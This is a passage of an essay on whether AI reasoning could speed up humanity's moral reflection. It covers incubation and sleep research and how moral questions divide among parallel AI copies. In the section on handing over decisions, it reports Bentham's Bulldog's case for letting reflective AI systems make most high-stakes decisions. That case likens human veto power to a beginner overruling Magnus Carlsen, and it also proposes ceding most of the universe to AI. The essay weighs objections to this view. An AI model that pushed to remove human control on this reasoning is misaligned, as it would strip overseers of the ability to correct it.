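The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, discusses two plans that face this problem. In the first, philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, the resulting models grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. It is serial because each generation must exist before it can grade the next, and a mistaken standard could pass down the whole line. Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several lines and trusting them where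 they converge.

The second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several AI systems that reason differently, for example in how much weight they give to intuitions, and see which do best on questions with checkable answers. People would then ask the best performers philosophical questions, perhaps mixing their views so that one system's quirks don't decide everything. The plan transfers a method of reasoning from checkable questions to philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this may not be enough in ethics, where a reasoner might also need the right starting intuitions.

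### Torges on learning and becoming

Torges thinks that people who expect AI to shorten the long reflection have run together two things that "reflection" can mean. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Reflection includes learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs, and becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides.
2. AI can speed up learning enormously, because it can find evidence and arguments quickly and in parallel.
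3. At least some questions about what to value have no answer waiting for people to discover it. People have to choose, and no procedure for choosing has special authority.
4. Telling someone what she would value after reflecting doesn't make her value it.
5. Only going through the reflection does that, and it takes time on the scale of a human life.

He concludes that AI can't speed up becoming, which he considers the real prize of the long reflection.

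The fourth premise is easy to accept in ordinary life. A woman furious with her brother may believe a friend's prediction that she will forgive him in ten years, and still not forgive him now. Torges imagines an AI system that simulates him countless times and reports that, if he reflected more, he would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure. He would believe the report and still not care about the crystal.

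Predicting his choice wouldn't help either. If he hears the prediction and it still comes true, either he would have made that choice anyway or the prediction caused it. He sees a better role for AI as a mentor, coach, friend or artist, who can influence a person's choice without making it for her.

The fifth premise is weaker because it combines two claims. A person may have to go through a change herself without needing a lifetime to do it. Some people have given up meat within days of reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, and a mentor who knew exactly which conversation a person needed might cause other changes almost as fast. Torges also allows that AI could help people digest new knowledge much faster. But many people who decide that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it, so a change of belief can come long before a change in what moves them to act.

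Even if people need decades to change what they value, a long reflection might not need 10,000 years, because billions of people can change during the same decades. The time needed depends on the slowest change, including any wait for earlier changes to finish. If some changes require several generations to grow up with the results of earlier ones, as Soares thought happened with scientific concepts, the reflection could still take centuries.

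The premise is also about people. If an AI reasoner can come to value something new by reflecting, it can do so at its own speed, and an operator can then make copies that have the new values without repeating the reflection. A person can't receive a change of value that way. Even if a perfect simulation of the angry woman forgave her brother within the hour, she would have only a report that it had.

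### Idealised values and transformative experience

Some anti-realists would say that the report is all she needs, because a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith once found this view attractive, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard, partly because different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. He also objects that the view makes people passive, as if they could always wait to find out who they would become. He concludes that they must actively create themselves, often in the here and now.

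He imagines a vastly more intelligent version of himself, whose favourite world might make no sense to him as he is. Given a choice between that world and one full of happy puppies, he thinks the puppies are a fairly safe choice. A person could narrow the gap between herself and such a version by changing in small steps and approving each one before taking it. This would keep her in charge, but the steps would have to come one after another, because the person who approves the tenth has already been through the first nine.

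The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is the choice of whether to become a vampire. The chooser's friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but the chooser can't know what it would be like for herself, and her friends may love it only because the change altered their tastes. Paul thinks that having a first child can be like this. She argues that people can't choose rationally in such cases by imagining how each outcome would feel, though they can choose to find out who they would become.

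A million simulated parents could tell a couple how likely they were to be glad they had a child, but the couple wouldn't know what it was like to love that child. The evidence might still be very useful, and critics of Paul think it can be enough for a rational choice.

It is unclear how much of moral reflection resembles this. A person can follow a proof that five principles conflict without having a transformative experience, but caring for a dying parent may change how they see euthanasia in a way that no description had. Sliwa objects to Hills's account partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding.

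An AI system that had never felt pain might similarly fail to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog finds this somewhat worrying, but notes that models pick up many human intuitions from their training and already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. This agreement shows that models have the right verdict about pain, which on Hills's account is less than understanding. To find out whether they also understand, people would have to test how well the models judge unfamiliar cases. If moral insight does require consciousness, Bentham's Bulldog suggests creating conscious AI systems to do the reflecting.

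### Handing over the decisions instead

If people can't receive the results of a long reflection, they could let the reasoners who did the reflecting decide. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. People would first need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy, would not lock in their current values, and had made good decisions when less was at stake. Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping human control after that to giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

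Bentham's Bulldog expects that if a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important, most of them wouldn't care much, and concludes that they shouldn't be the ones deciding. Torges starts from much the same observation but infers that people must go through the change in values themselves.

Moral realism makes the second conclusion more attractive. If there are moral facts, finding them is a kind of learning, and Torges grants that AI could speed it up. He adds that people may still find the facts alien or abhorrent and refuse to act on them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a true moral claim is by definition about something people should care about, so someone whose wishes conflict with it ought to revise her wishes. Bentham's Bulldog compares her to someone about to drink from a glass she doesn't know is poisoned. The drinker would refuse if she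 knew more, so she already has a reason to refuse.

The comparison fits some cases better than others. The drinker wants to live, so one sentence about the poison changes what she does. But Torges would have to change what he wants in order to value the crystal. A realist can insist that he ought to want it, and that AI systems which already do would make better decisions than he would. Letting them decide would get the right thing done, but he would be no closer to valuing it.

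Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act as a parliament of the theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. If half of people would come to favour maximising total welfare, that theory would get half the seats. But the shares may depend on which kind of reflection the AI systems simulate, and in that case somebody has to choose which kind to use. Torges similarly argues that people who hand over decisions of any sort must still decide which AI system to trust with them, and that their present values will guide that choice.

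Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while reflective AI systems decide what happens in most of the rest of the universe. People could then take as long as they liked to change their own values, at least about matters in the solar system. They would still have to accept decisions they might never understand about distant galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of those galaxies resembled the repugnant conclusion.

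## Breaks, sleep and elapsed time

People who ask for time to think about a hard moral question often want to go through the arguments, but they also hope the question will look different after a walk or a night's sleep. Oderberg (2026), in *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that philosophers should greet each other with "Take your time!" If elapsed time itself improves thinking, an AI reasoner that fits years of thought into a month would miss some of that benefit, and so would a million copies working in parallel.

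The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of such an effect. He had worked hard for two weeks on a class of functions and then left on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He believed his mind had gone on working without his noticing. In 1926 the social psychologist Graham Wallas divided creative thinking into four stages: preparation, incubation (a break from the problem), illumination and verification. Anecdotes like Poincaré's can't show whether breaks help, because people tend to remember the breaks that ended in a discovery and forget the others.

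### Putting a problem aside

In a typical experiment, some people take a break partway through a problem and do something else, while others work straight through. Both groups spend the same total time on the problem. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), a meta-analysis by Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod, found that a break raised scores by 0.29 standard deviations on average. It covered 117 studies, according to Kenneth Gilhooly's later review, *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*. With an effect of that size, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (2024), by Liu, Li and colleagues, combined 195 results from 52 studies and found a larger effect of 0.393, which would raise that chance to about 61%.

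Breaks helped most with tasks that have many possible answers, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, where the average effect in Sio and Ormerod's analysis was about 0.65. People also gained more if they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and if they spent the break on something easy rather than demanding. An easy activity could even be better than rest. In moral deliberation, breaks may help more with thinking of new objections or policies than with choosing between two known policies, because thinking of new ones is more like the brick task.

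Breaks in laboratory studies usually last minutes or hours. Even if an AI reasoner needed the same breaks as a person, it could take many of them in a month. Breaks would seriously limit how far moral reflection could be compressed only if the reflection required a very long series of them, with each stretch of work depending on the break before it.

### Sleeping on a hidden rule

In the most famous experiment on sleep and insight, from 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave people strings of eight digits, made up of 1s, 4s and 9s, and two rules for working through each string. The seventh result was the answer. The researchers didn't mention that the last three results always repeated the three before them in reverse order. The second result was therefore the same as the seventh, and anyone who noticed this could stop after two steps.

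People practised on 90 strings and returned eight hours later. Of the 22 who slept, 13 found the shortcut, compared with five of the 22 who stayed awake at night and five of the 22 who stayed awake during the day. The daytime group's result makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for the difference. Only five of the 20 people who slept without practising first found the shortcut, so sleep alone was not enough. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) gives about 20% as the usual rate of discovery on this task and reports that a night's sleep tripled it.

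Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, used the same puzzle with a 20-minute rest. Participants reclined in a dark room holding a bottle, a method Thomas Edison supposedly used to wake himself just as he dozed off. Those who spent about a minute in the lightest stage of sleep found the rule far more often than those who stayed awake. People who slept more deeply did not get this benefit.

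In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this pattern with a different task. People watched clouds of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered. Later, without announcement, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct button, which made the task much easier. Löwe and colleagues had predicted that light sleep would help and deeper sleep would not. They found no clear benefit from light sleep, but people who reached the next stage, N2, discovered the colour rule more often than those who stayed awake.

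In both nap experiments, the researchers grouped people by how they happened to sleep and could not assign them to a sleep stage. People who doze off easily may differ in other ways from those who don't. The groups were also small, with only 14 deeper sleepers in the first experiment. The two experiments' results look more alike when all sleepers are counted together, regardless of how deeply they slept. In the first, 58% of sleepers and 31% of the others found the rule, compared with 76% and 56% in the second. However, the second difference could easily be due to chance.

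### Why sleep helps with some puzzles and not others

In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) asked 77 people to explain ten magic tricks and solve three classic puzzles, such as connecting a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Everyone made two attempts, some in a row and others with a break of about three hours, during which they either slept or stayed awake. At the second attempt, every group solved about a fifth of the tricks it had missed the first time. Neither sleep nor the break made a difference on the tricks or the puzzles.

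In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) gave participants a riddle: "Zoe throws a stone and it lands in the sky. How?" The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the diagram is called the sky. Participants rated how closely 190 pairs of words were related before and after a 90-minute break. REM sleep, the stage known for vivid dreams, strengthened associations between distant ideas and weakened some of those behind the usual reading of the riddle. But people who had REM sleep were no more likely to solve it.

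| Experiment | What people had to find | Success if awake | Success if asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Shortcut in strings of digits | 23% | 59% after a night |
| Lacaux and colleagues | The same shortcut | 31% | 83% after the lightest sleep, 14% after deeper sleep |
| Löwe and colleagues | Colour rule for moving dots | 56% | 64% after the lightest sleep, 86% after deeper sleep |
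| Schönauer and colleagues | Methods behind the remaining magic tricks | 22% | 19% |
| Bieth and colleagues | Answer to the hopscotch riddle | 20% | 11% with REM sleep, 5% without |

The positive results come from tasks in which people had already seen the pattern many times without noticing it. The tricks and the riddle instead required people to give up an assumption and think of something that wasn't in front of them. Sleep may help people find a pattern in what they have experienced but do little to change how they picture a problem. *A short nap boosts problem-solving by strengthening hidden connections* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study that fits this explanation, in which a nap helped people apply a known solution to a similar problem.

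Other explanations are possible. The hopscotch riddle may have been too hard, since only ten of the 84 people still working on it after the break solved it. Ten tricks may also have been too many to attempt at once. Schönauer and colleagues calculated that their experiment could have detected a medium-sized benefit from sleep, but that detecting a very small one would require more than 750 people. The positive findings are also uncertain. Wagner's group failed to reproduce the high success rate in a later study, and another team found the benefit in young people but not in older ones.

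Moral inquiry includes both kinds of work. Someone who has judged hundreds of cases may notice a principle that runs through them, as people noticed the colour rule. But Hugh, who weighed lives against wrongs to the dead, might need to realise that he should have asked who can speak for a dead person. That is closer to solving the hopscotch riddle, and these experiments give little reason to think a night's sleep would help him.

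### Whether AI could get the benefit without waiting

Psychologists don't agree on why breaks help. In a 2014 review, *Creativity*, Simone Ritter and Ap Dijksterhuis acknowledge that the results don't settle whether the mind keeps working unconsciously during a break or people just relax, forget a bad idea or change their approach. Most of these explanations suggest a way for an AI reasoner to get the same benefit without waiting.

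Forgetting is the easiest to imitate. A person who is stuck may keep returning to the same failed idea until a break lets it fade. Lacaux's successful participants needed another 94 trials on average after resuming before they found the rule, which is consistent with the rest making the discovery easier rather than producing it. An AI operator can delete the failed attempts and immediately start a new chain of thought, or start many together. If each fresh start has a 10% chance of avoiding the wrong approach, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will avoid it.

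But a fresh start doesn't help if the wrong approach comes from the model's training, because every new copy will begin with it. Deleting text also removes anything useful the reasoner has learned. A summary could preserve that, but it might preserve the mistake too. If Hugh's copies received notes describing organ donation as a choice between saving lives and respecting the dead, they would probably keep treating it that way.

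Sleep may also weaken habits. Löwe and colleagues compare it to regularisation, a technique that shrinks the numbers stored in a neural network during training so that the network relies less on irrelevant details. In earlier work, they found that simple networks trained with regularisation and random noise improved in sudden jumps, much like people who have an insight. Too much or too little regularisation made the jumps less typical. The jumps came from more training, with no pause. The comparison with sleep is speculative, since researchers don't know whether this kind of shrinking happens in the brain during the sleep stages in the experiment.

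Another theory is that thinking about a problem activates related ideas, which slowly activate others until one of them suggests the answer. Gilhooly thinks this is the main reason breaks help. It would explain why breaks help people find a word that goes with "dust", "cereal" and "fish" ("bowl") more than they help with magic tricks. A language model can list a hundred associations in seconds, and a hundred copies can each follow one of them further. An operator can also make the model choose its words more randomly, which produces more ideas that are less obvious but also more that are useless.

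Sometimes a chance observation gives someone a hint, as when Archimedes supposedly saw how to measure the volume of a crown while getting into his bath. People come across such hints one at a time, but an operator could give 10,000 copies a different article each and ask whether it suggests anything about the problem. This works only for hints that already exist, and some take time to appear. If a country introduced compulsory organ donation, the reactions of bereaved families might suggest an objection that nobody had considered, but no copy could read about those reactions until people had lived under the law.

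The brain also replays recent experiences during sleep, which may strengthen the memories or combine them in new ways. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) tried to influence this process with sounds. They gave 20 people puzzles that were each paired with a different soundtrack. Nearly all the participants were frequent lucid dreamers, who often realise that they are dreaming. During REM sleep, the researchers played the soundtracks for half of the puzzles that each person had failed to solve. The sounds made people dream about those puzzles more often, but improved their later solving only if their dreams had responded to the sounds. The researchers chose the analysis that showed this improvement after seeing the data.

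It is also uncertain how well sleep extracts the general meaning of what people have learned. *Sleep links gist abstraction to veridical memory* reports a preregistered online study of about 400 people that tested whether sleep makes people falsely remember items that fit the theme of what they had studied. The study found no overall effect, although these errors increased after sleep among people who remembered the real material well. In any case, replay has a long-established counterpart in AI. Some programs that learn by trial and error store their past experiences and train on random samples of them. This takes computing time, but a developer can run it at any hour and spread the work over many machines.

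### Evidence of hidden work

The last possibility, which Poincaré favoured, is that people continue to reason about a problem without being aware of it. Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026), in *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, looked for signs of this in people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. They gave 40 people four minutes on a puzzle about three wrongly labelled boxes of black and white balls. Nobody solved it. Everyone then did easy sums for eight minutes and tried the puzzle again, and 11 people solved it. During the sums, the pupils of those 11 had stayed wide, while the pupils of the others had gradually shrunk, as did those of 42 people who did the sums without having seen the puzzle.

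This is suggestive, but there are simpler explanations. The solvers may have thought about the boxes consciously between sums, or they may have put more effort into everything. The statistical evidence was also weak, with a p-value of 0.048 and only 11 solvers. Because nobody worked on the puzzle without a break, the experiment doesn't show that the break helped.

Some psychologists have proposed that people benefit from breaks because their minds wander during easy activities. *Propensity or diversity?* (2022) calls the evidence for this inconsistent. In a 2025 study, *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, mind wandering had no visible effect on tasks with many possible answers and helped only a little with easy problems that had one answer. People gained more when they managed to keep reflecting on the problem during the break.

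If the benefit of a break comes from extra thinking, conscious or not, an AI system can get it by doing that thinking. One copy can continue with the problem while another turns to something else. Steps that must happen in order will still take time, but no more than other reasoning of the same length.

An AI system can also use time when nobody is asking it anything. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin and colleagues gave models the background to a problem before the question arrived. The models worked out facts likely to be useful and wrote them down. Once the question came, they needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy on two sets of mathematical problems. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background, and it used less computation per question when several questions shared one background.

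Despite the name, this resembles studying for an exam more than sleeping on a problem. A model could study every country's law on organ donation before anyone asked for a verdict. The preparation would still take time, but people would wait less for the answer.

### Asking the same person again

Time can also help by making a person's second opinion more independent of her first. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. People answered each question and then, without warning, had to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, an effect Vul and Pashler called the crowd within. Averaging in an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess would have, compared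 with about a third as much after three weeks.

Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem (2018) examined 1.2 million guesses from three competitions in which casino visitors estimated the number of objects in a container. They found that averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy more when time had passed between them. But even the average of a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

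Suppose a person's guess has an average squared error of 100, of which 20 comes from a mistake that nearly everyone shares, 40 from her own lasting bias, and 40 from whatever happened to come to mind at that moment. Averaging unlimited guesses of her own removes only the last part, leaving an error of 60. Averaging one of her guesses with one from a stranger halves the last two parts, which also leaves 60. The casino result therefore suggests that lasting bias and momentary noise are about equally large. In terms of effective votes, all of a person's later guesses together are worth about as much as one guess from someone else.

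The delay probably helps because people stay close to their first guess while they remember it. A new copy of an AI model has no memory of an earlier answer, so an operator who wants a second opinion gains nothing by waiting three weeks. But the copy still has the model's lasting biases, so asking a different model works better, just as asking a different person does.

### Choosing while distracted

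In the mid-2000s, Dijksterhuis went further than the research on breaks and argued that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought for complicated decisions. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described four imaginary cars to participants, including one with mostly good features. Some participants then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When each car had 12 features, the anagram group picked the best car more often.

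This differs from ordinary incubation because the distraction begins as soon as people have read the information, before any conscious work. Gilhooly's review cites a meta-analysis of 92 decision studies that found a small average benefit of about 0.22 standard deviations. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. They also found that the earlier positive results came from small studies, which are more likely to produce an effect by chance. The evidence that breaks help after a period of work is much stronger than the evidence that people should avoid conscious thought altogether.

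### Delay and moral judgment

Hardly any of this research involves moral questions, and the studies that do usually measure whether judgments change, not whether they improve.

In 2010 Jaap Ham and Kees van den Bos reported that a period of distraction made people more utilitarian about complicated moral dilemmas. They were testing Dijksterhuis's theory, which failed in the larger study, and that is a reason to doubt their result too.

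Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) found a more informative effect of delay. Participants read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no harm to either, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was not wrong. The two arguments had about the same effect on people who answered immediately. Those who had to wait two minutes found the behaviour more acceptable if they had read the strong argument. They presumably spent the two minutes thinking, which at the pace of speech comes to about 300 words. Claude Fable 5.2 could write that many in four seconds.

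More time doesn't always change people's minds. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) gave trolley problems and similar dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Whether people had to answer quickly or wait had no effect on their judgments. The dilemmas were of familiar kinds and came with no new argument to assess, so people may have had little to think about in the extra time.

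Moral judgments also fluctuate from week to week. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same life-and-death dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and many of the ratings changed. Someone who averaged her own ratings, as in the guessing experiments, might therefore remove some of the influence of her mood, but she would keep any prejudice she held all three times.

Researchers could randomly assign people to work on a moral problem without a break, or to return to it after a night's sleep or a day awake. They could then count the relevant considerations each person noticed, using criteria like those that experts wrote for *MOREBENCH*. This would show whether the break improved the reasoning, though not who had reached the right verdict. An equivalent test for AI would have one group of copies follow a single long line of thought and another restart several times,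 with the same number of tokens for each.

How often people need to sleep on a question may limit how fast they can deliberate. A month has 30 nights, enough for a few difficult decisions. But AI copies might finish 200 rounds of revision in about eight days, and a person who wanted to sleep on the results of each round would need more than six months.

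## Which moral questions divide well and which do not

How many rounds a moral question needs depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. Herbert Simon studied this kind of dependence in systems generally. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If some cubicles start out hot and others cold, those in the same room reach about the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out.

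Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Over several days, the other rooms do affect it, but only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. A moral question with this structure would suit parallel reasoners, because each group could settle its own part and then share only its overall conclusion with the others.

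Simon also imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes only about 500. Ten people with one dial each could open the clicking safe after at most 100 tries apiece, but without the clicks they would still need about five billion billion each. Checking each part separately saves far more time than adding people.

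In his essays on factored cognition, Rafael Harth suggests that a good split of a question hides complexity, meaning that whoever combines the answers needs only a few words from each part and can ignore the work behind them. For example, an hour spent studying a chess position produces many connected ideas that nobody could summarise briefly, but someone who asks how good one particular bishop move is may only need to hear that it is terrible.

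These ideas suggest five tests for a moral question:

1. Can someone state each part before anyone has answered the others?
2. Does each answer fit in a short message?
3. Can someone check an answer without seeing the rest?
4. Do people agree on a rule for combining the answers?
5. How many rounds of revision will the parts probably need?

An operator could partly measure how much the parts of a question depend on one another. To test whether part A depends on part B, the operator could give 100 copies of an AI model part A alone, and give another 100 copies part A together with the answer to B. If both groups give much the same answers, A probably doesn't depend much on B, though every copy might overlook the same connection.

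Overlooking connections between the parts of a question is a serious danger. Simon notes that an outline has no place for detailed links between subtopics under different headings, so people tend to lose them. Hugh lost one when he weighed 700 lives without learning that the people who would die on the other side of the comparison belonged to a mistreated minority. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, thinks Simon was a little optimistic to hope that such links matter less than the main structure, because their effects are hard to predict.

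### Five questions compared

The table applies the tests to five questions. The entries are rough judgments, and the last column is guesswork.

| Question | Parts stated in advance? | Short answers? | Parts checked alone? | Agreed way to combine? | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do people judge hundreds of variants of one case? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for counting judgments | One, or several to explain the results |
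| How does welfare compare across species? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | A few |
| What is the moral status of AI systems? | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Several |
| How should people rank populations? | Partly | For proofs, not for theories | For proofs, not for theories | No | Many |
| What would a good long-term future contain? | Hardly | No | Rarely | No | Unknown |

### Hundreds of variants of one case

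Collecting moral judgments divides almost perfectly among parallel reasoners. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They varied nine factors, including the ages of the people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and collected about 40 million decisions. No participant needed to know what another had chosen. If each of the nine factors had two versions, there would be 512 variants, and 512 AI copies could judge them at once. Giving each copy only one variant would also keep the order of the cases from affecting the judgments.

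Explaining the judgments takes longer, because each new explanation may call for another batch of cases to test it. One explanation of why it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others is that this uses him as a means. Judith Thomson tested this explanation with a case in which a side track loops back towards the five. If someone diverts the trolley onto the loop, it will hit one man, and only his body will stop it from going round to kill the five. This also uses him as a means, yet Thomson thought it was permissible. Nobody had much reason to include such a variant until someone had proposed the explanation it tests.

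This classification is the most certain of the five when it comes to collecting judgments, because researchers already collect them on a huge scale. But adding participants can't settle whether those judgments are correct.

### Welfare across species

*Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, presents the results of a project that ran from May 2021 to October 2022 and aimed to compare the welfare of 11 farmed species with that of humans. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, so an estimate of 0.5 means that this difference is half as large as a human's.

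The researchers made assumptions about why pleasure and pain evolved, listed traits that might indicate how intense an animal's feelings can be, searched the literature for evidence of each trait, and combined the results.

The literature search for Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* was easy to divide. The table covers over 90 traits in 11 species, which makes about a thousand small questions, such as whether carp can learn to suppress a response that used to bring a reward. People can state these questions in advance, answer each in a word and check the answer against published studies. Many of the answers were "unknown", especially for emotional traits. AI copies could read the existing studies very quickly, but filling the gaps would require experiments on live animals.

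| Species | Middle estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

These figures already allow for doubt about whether each species feels anything, and they are short enough for others to use without repeating the research. In Rethink Priorities' example, a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and life in a cage leaves her halfway to her worst possible state. Moving to a cage-free barn leaves her a quarter of the way there. If welfare ranges extend equally far above and below neutral, the move is worth 10% × 25%, or 0.025 years of healthy human life, for each year she lives.

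Choosing the assumptions and combining the results need a single line of thought. Rethink Priorities built several models and left some out of the final estimates, one because critics could accuse it of favouring animals, another because it lacked data, and two because they relied on further assumptions. It also assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more.

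A one-word answer can also leave out important differences. Humans and chickens both score "present" for parental care, although they care for their young very differently. Rethink Priorities acknowledges the problem but sees no way to measure the difference without controversial assumptions that would probably favour humans.

The researchers found it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon. They let the result stand because they worried that they were biased towards vertebrates and could not adjust the scores without being arbitrary. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium might instead have treated the result as a reason to reconsider the traits or their weights. The project divided well partly because the researchers didn't use their doubts about the conclusion to revise the earlier steps. The evidence that people can divide the data-gathering is strong, but one project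 shows much less about how many rounds of revision a settled answer would need.

### The moral status of AI systems

The question of whether AI systems are conscious has a similar structure. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) splits it into 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence. Thirteen "stances", ranging from scientific theories to informal views, determine how strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness.

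For the leading language models of 2024, the researchers used 16 expert surveys, ten of which covered only some of the indicators. So people had already divided up this part of the work, and AI copies could divide it much further.

The evidence lowered the overall probability that such a model is conscious from a starting value of one in six to 8%. The results for individual stances ranged from 2% to 57%. Weighting the stances by how plausible 13 experts found them gave the same overall result as weighting them equally.

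The starting probability mattered much more. Shiller and colleagues chose one in six largely because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they warn against concluding that these models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They estimate that the evidence as a whole multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 0.43. If that ratio stays fixed, someone who starts at 50% ends at about 30%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at about 79%. Surveying more experts about the indicators would not help anyone choose a starting probability.

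The parts are also less separate than the model assumes. It treats indicators of the same feature as independent, given whether that feature is present, and Shiller and colleagues call this unrealistic. They compare the risk of counting the same evidence twice to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it.

*The Economist* used the model with updated data in August 2026. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* mentions other work by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Eleos AI and Reciprocal Research, and describes their field's results as scattered across journals, preprints, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts. The evidence already comes from many places at once, and combining it is a separate task.

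Even a firm answer about consciousness would not settle moral status. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's leading AI systems, even if conscious, would lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires. Hoel and Aguirre think the swarm-like nature of these systems makes the problem worse. With animals, people can usually count the individuals and then ask how much each one matters. But if 10,000 copies of a model work as a group, deciding how many individuals there are may depend on what makes an individual matter.

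The part that needs one long line of thought is therefore working out which kinds of consciousness matter, and why, while theories of consciousness are still changing. A new theory could add indicators that nobody has looked for, so the classification is only moderately certain.

### Population ethics

AI copies can share the work of finding and checking contradictions in population ethics. Deciding which principle to give up after a result like the mere addition paradox is harder to divide. A reasoner who escapes the paradox by denying that "better than" is transitive has to reconsider every other argument that relies on ranking outcomes, so a short message cannot convey the whole answer.

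In 2021, almost four decades after Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion, 29 philosophers and economists jointly published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory which implies the conclusion is not necessarily inadequate, but they did not propose a theory that everyone should accept. Their agreement created more work by making some rejected theories worth considering again.

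The field has repeatedly cycled through theories and objections, which suggests that its core work is a long series of steps that must be done in order. This evidence is only moderately strong, because few people have worked on the subject and a larger field might have moved faster.

### A good long-term future

What a good long-term future would contain depends on the previous three questions: which beings count, how their lives compare and how many there should be. A plan for filling other star systems with digital minds could be wonderful or worthless depending on whether those minds are conscious.

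Copies can still work on some parts in parallel. They could estimate how many beings a star's energy could support, or look for ways a proposed constitution might lead to tyranny. MacAskill's idea of viatopia also separates the next step from the final destination.

Another useful split would separate moral views on which a limited amount of something is enough from views on which more is always better. If a view requires only that humanity and the Earth survive, people could satisfy it with a tiny share of the universe's resources before deciding what to do with the rest. But this approach fails when people who hold the view also object to what happens elsewhere. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create suffering minds would not accept a galaxy full of them in exchange for a protected Earth.

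This question clearly divides badly now. It is much less certain that it always will, because its parts may become easier to separate as people learn more about consciousness and welfare.

### When the hard thinking produces the split

The tests apply to a question as people currently understand it, and a new concept can change the result. Simon shows how redescribing something can reveal structure that was already there. One of his examples is a square of 64 letters that someone can describe with 35 symbols after noticing that the same blocks recur. The debate about legal punishment is an example from moral philosophy.

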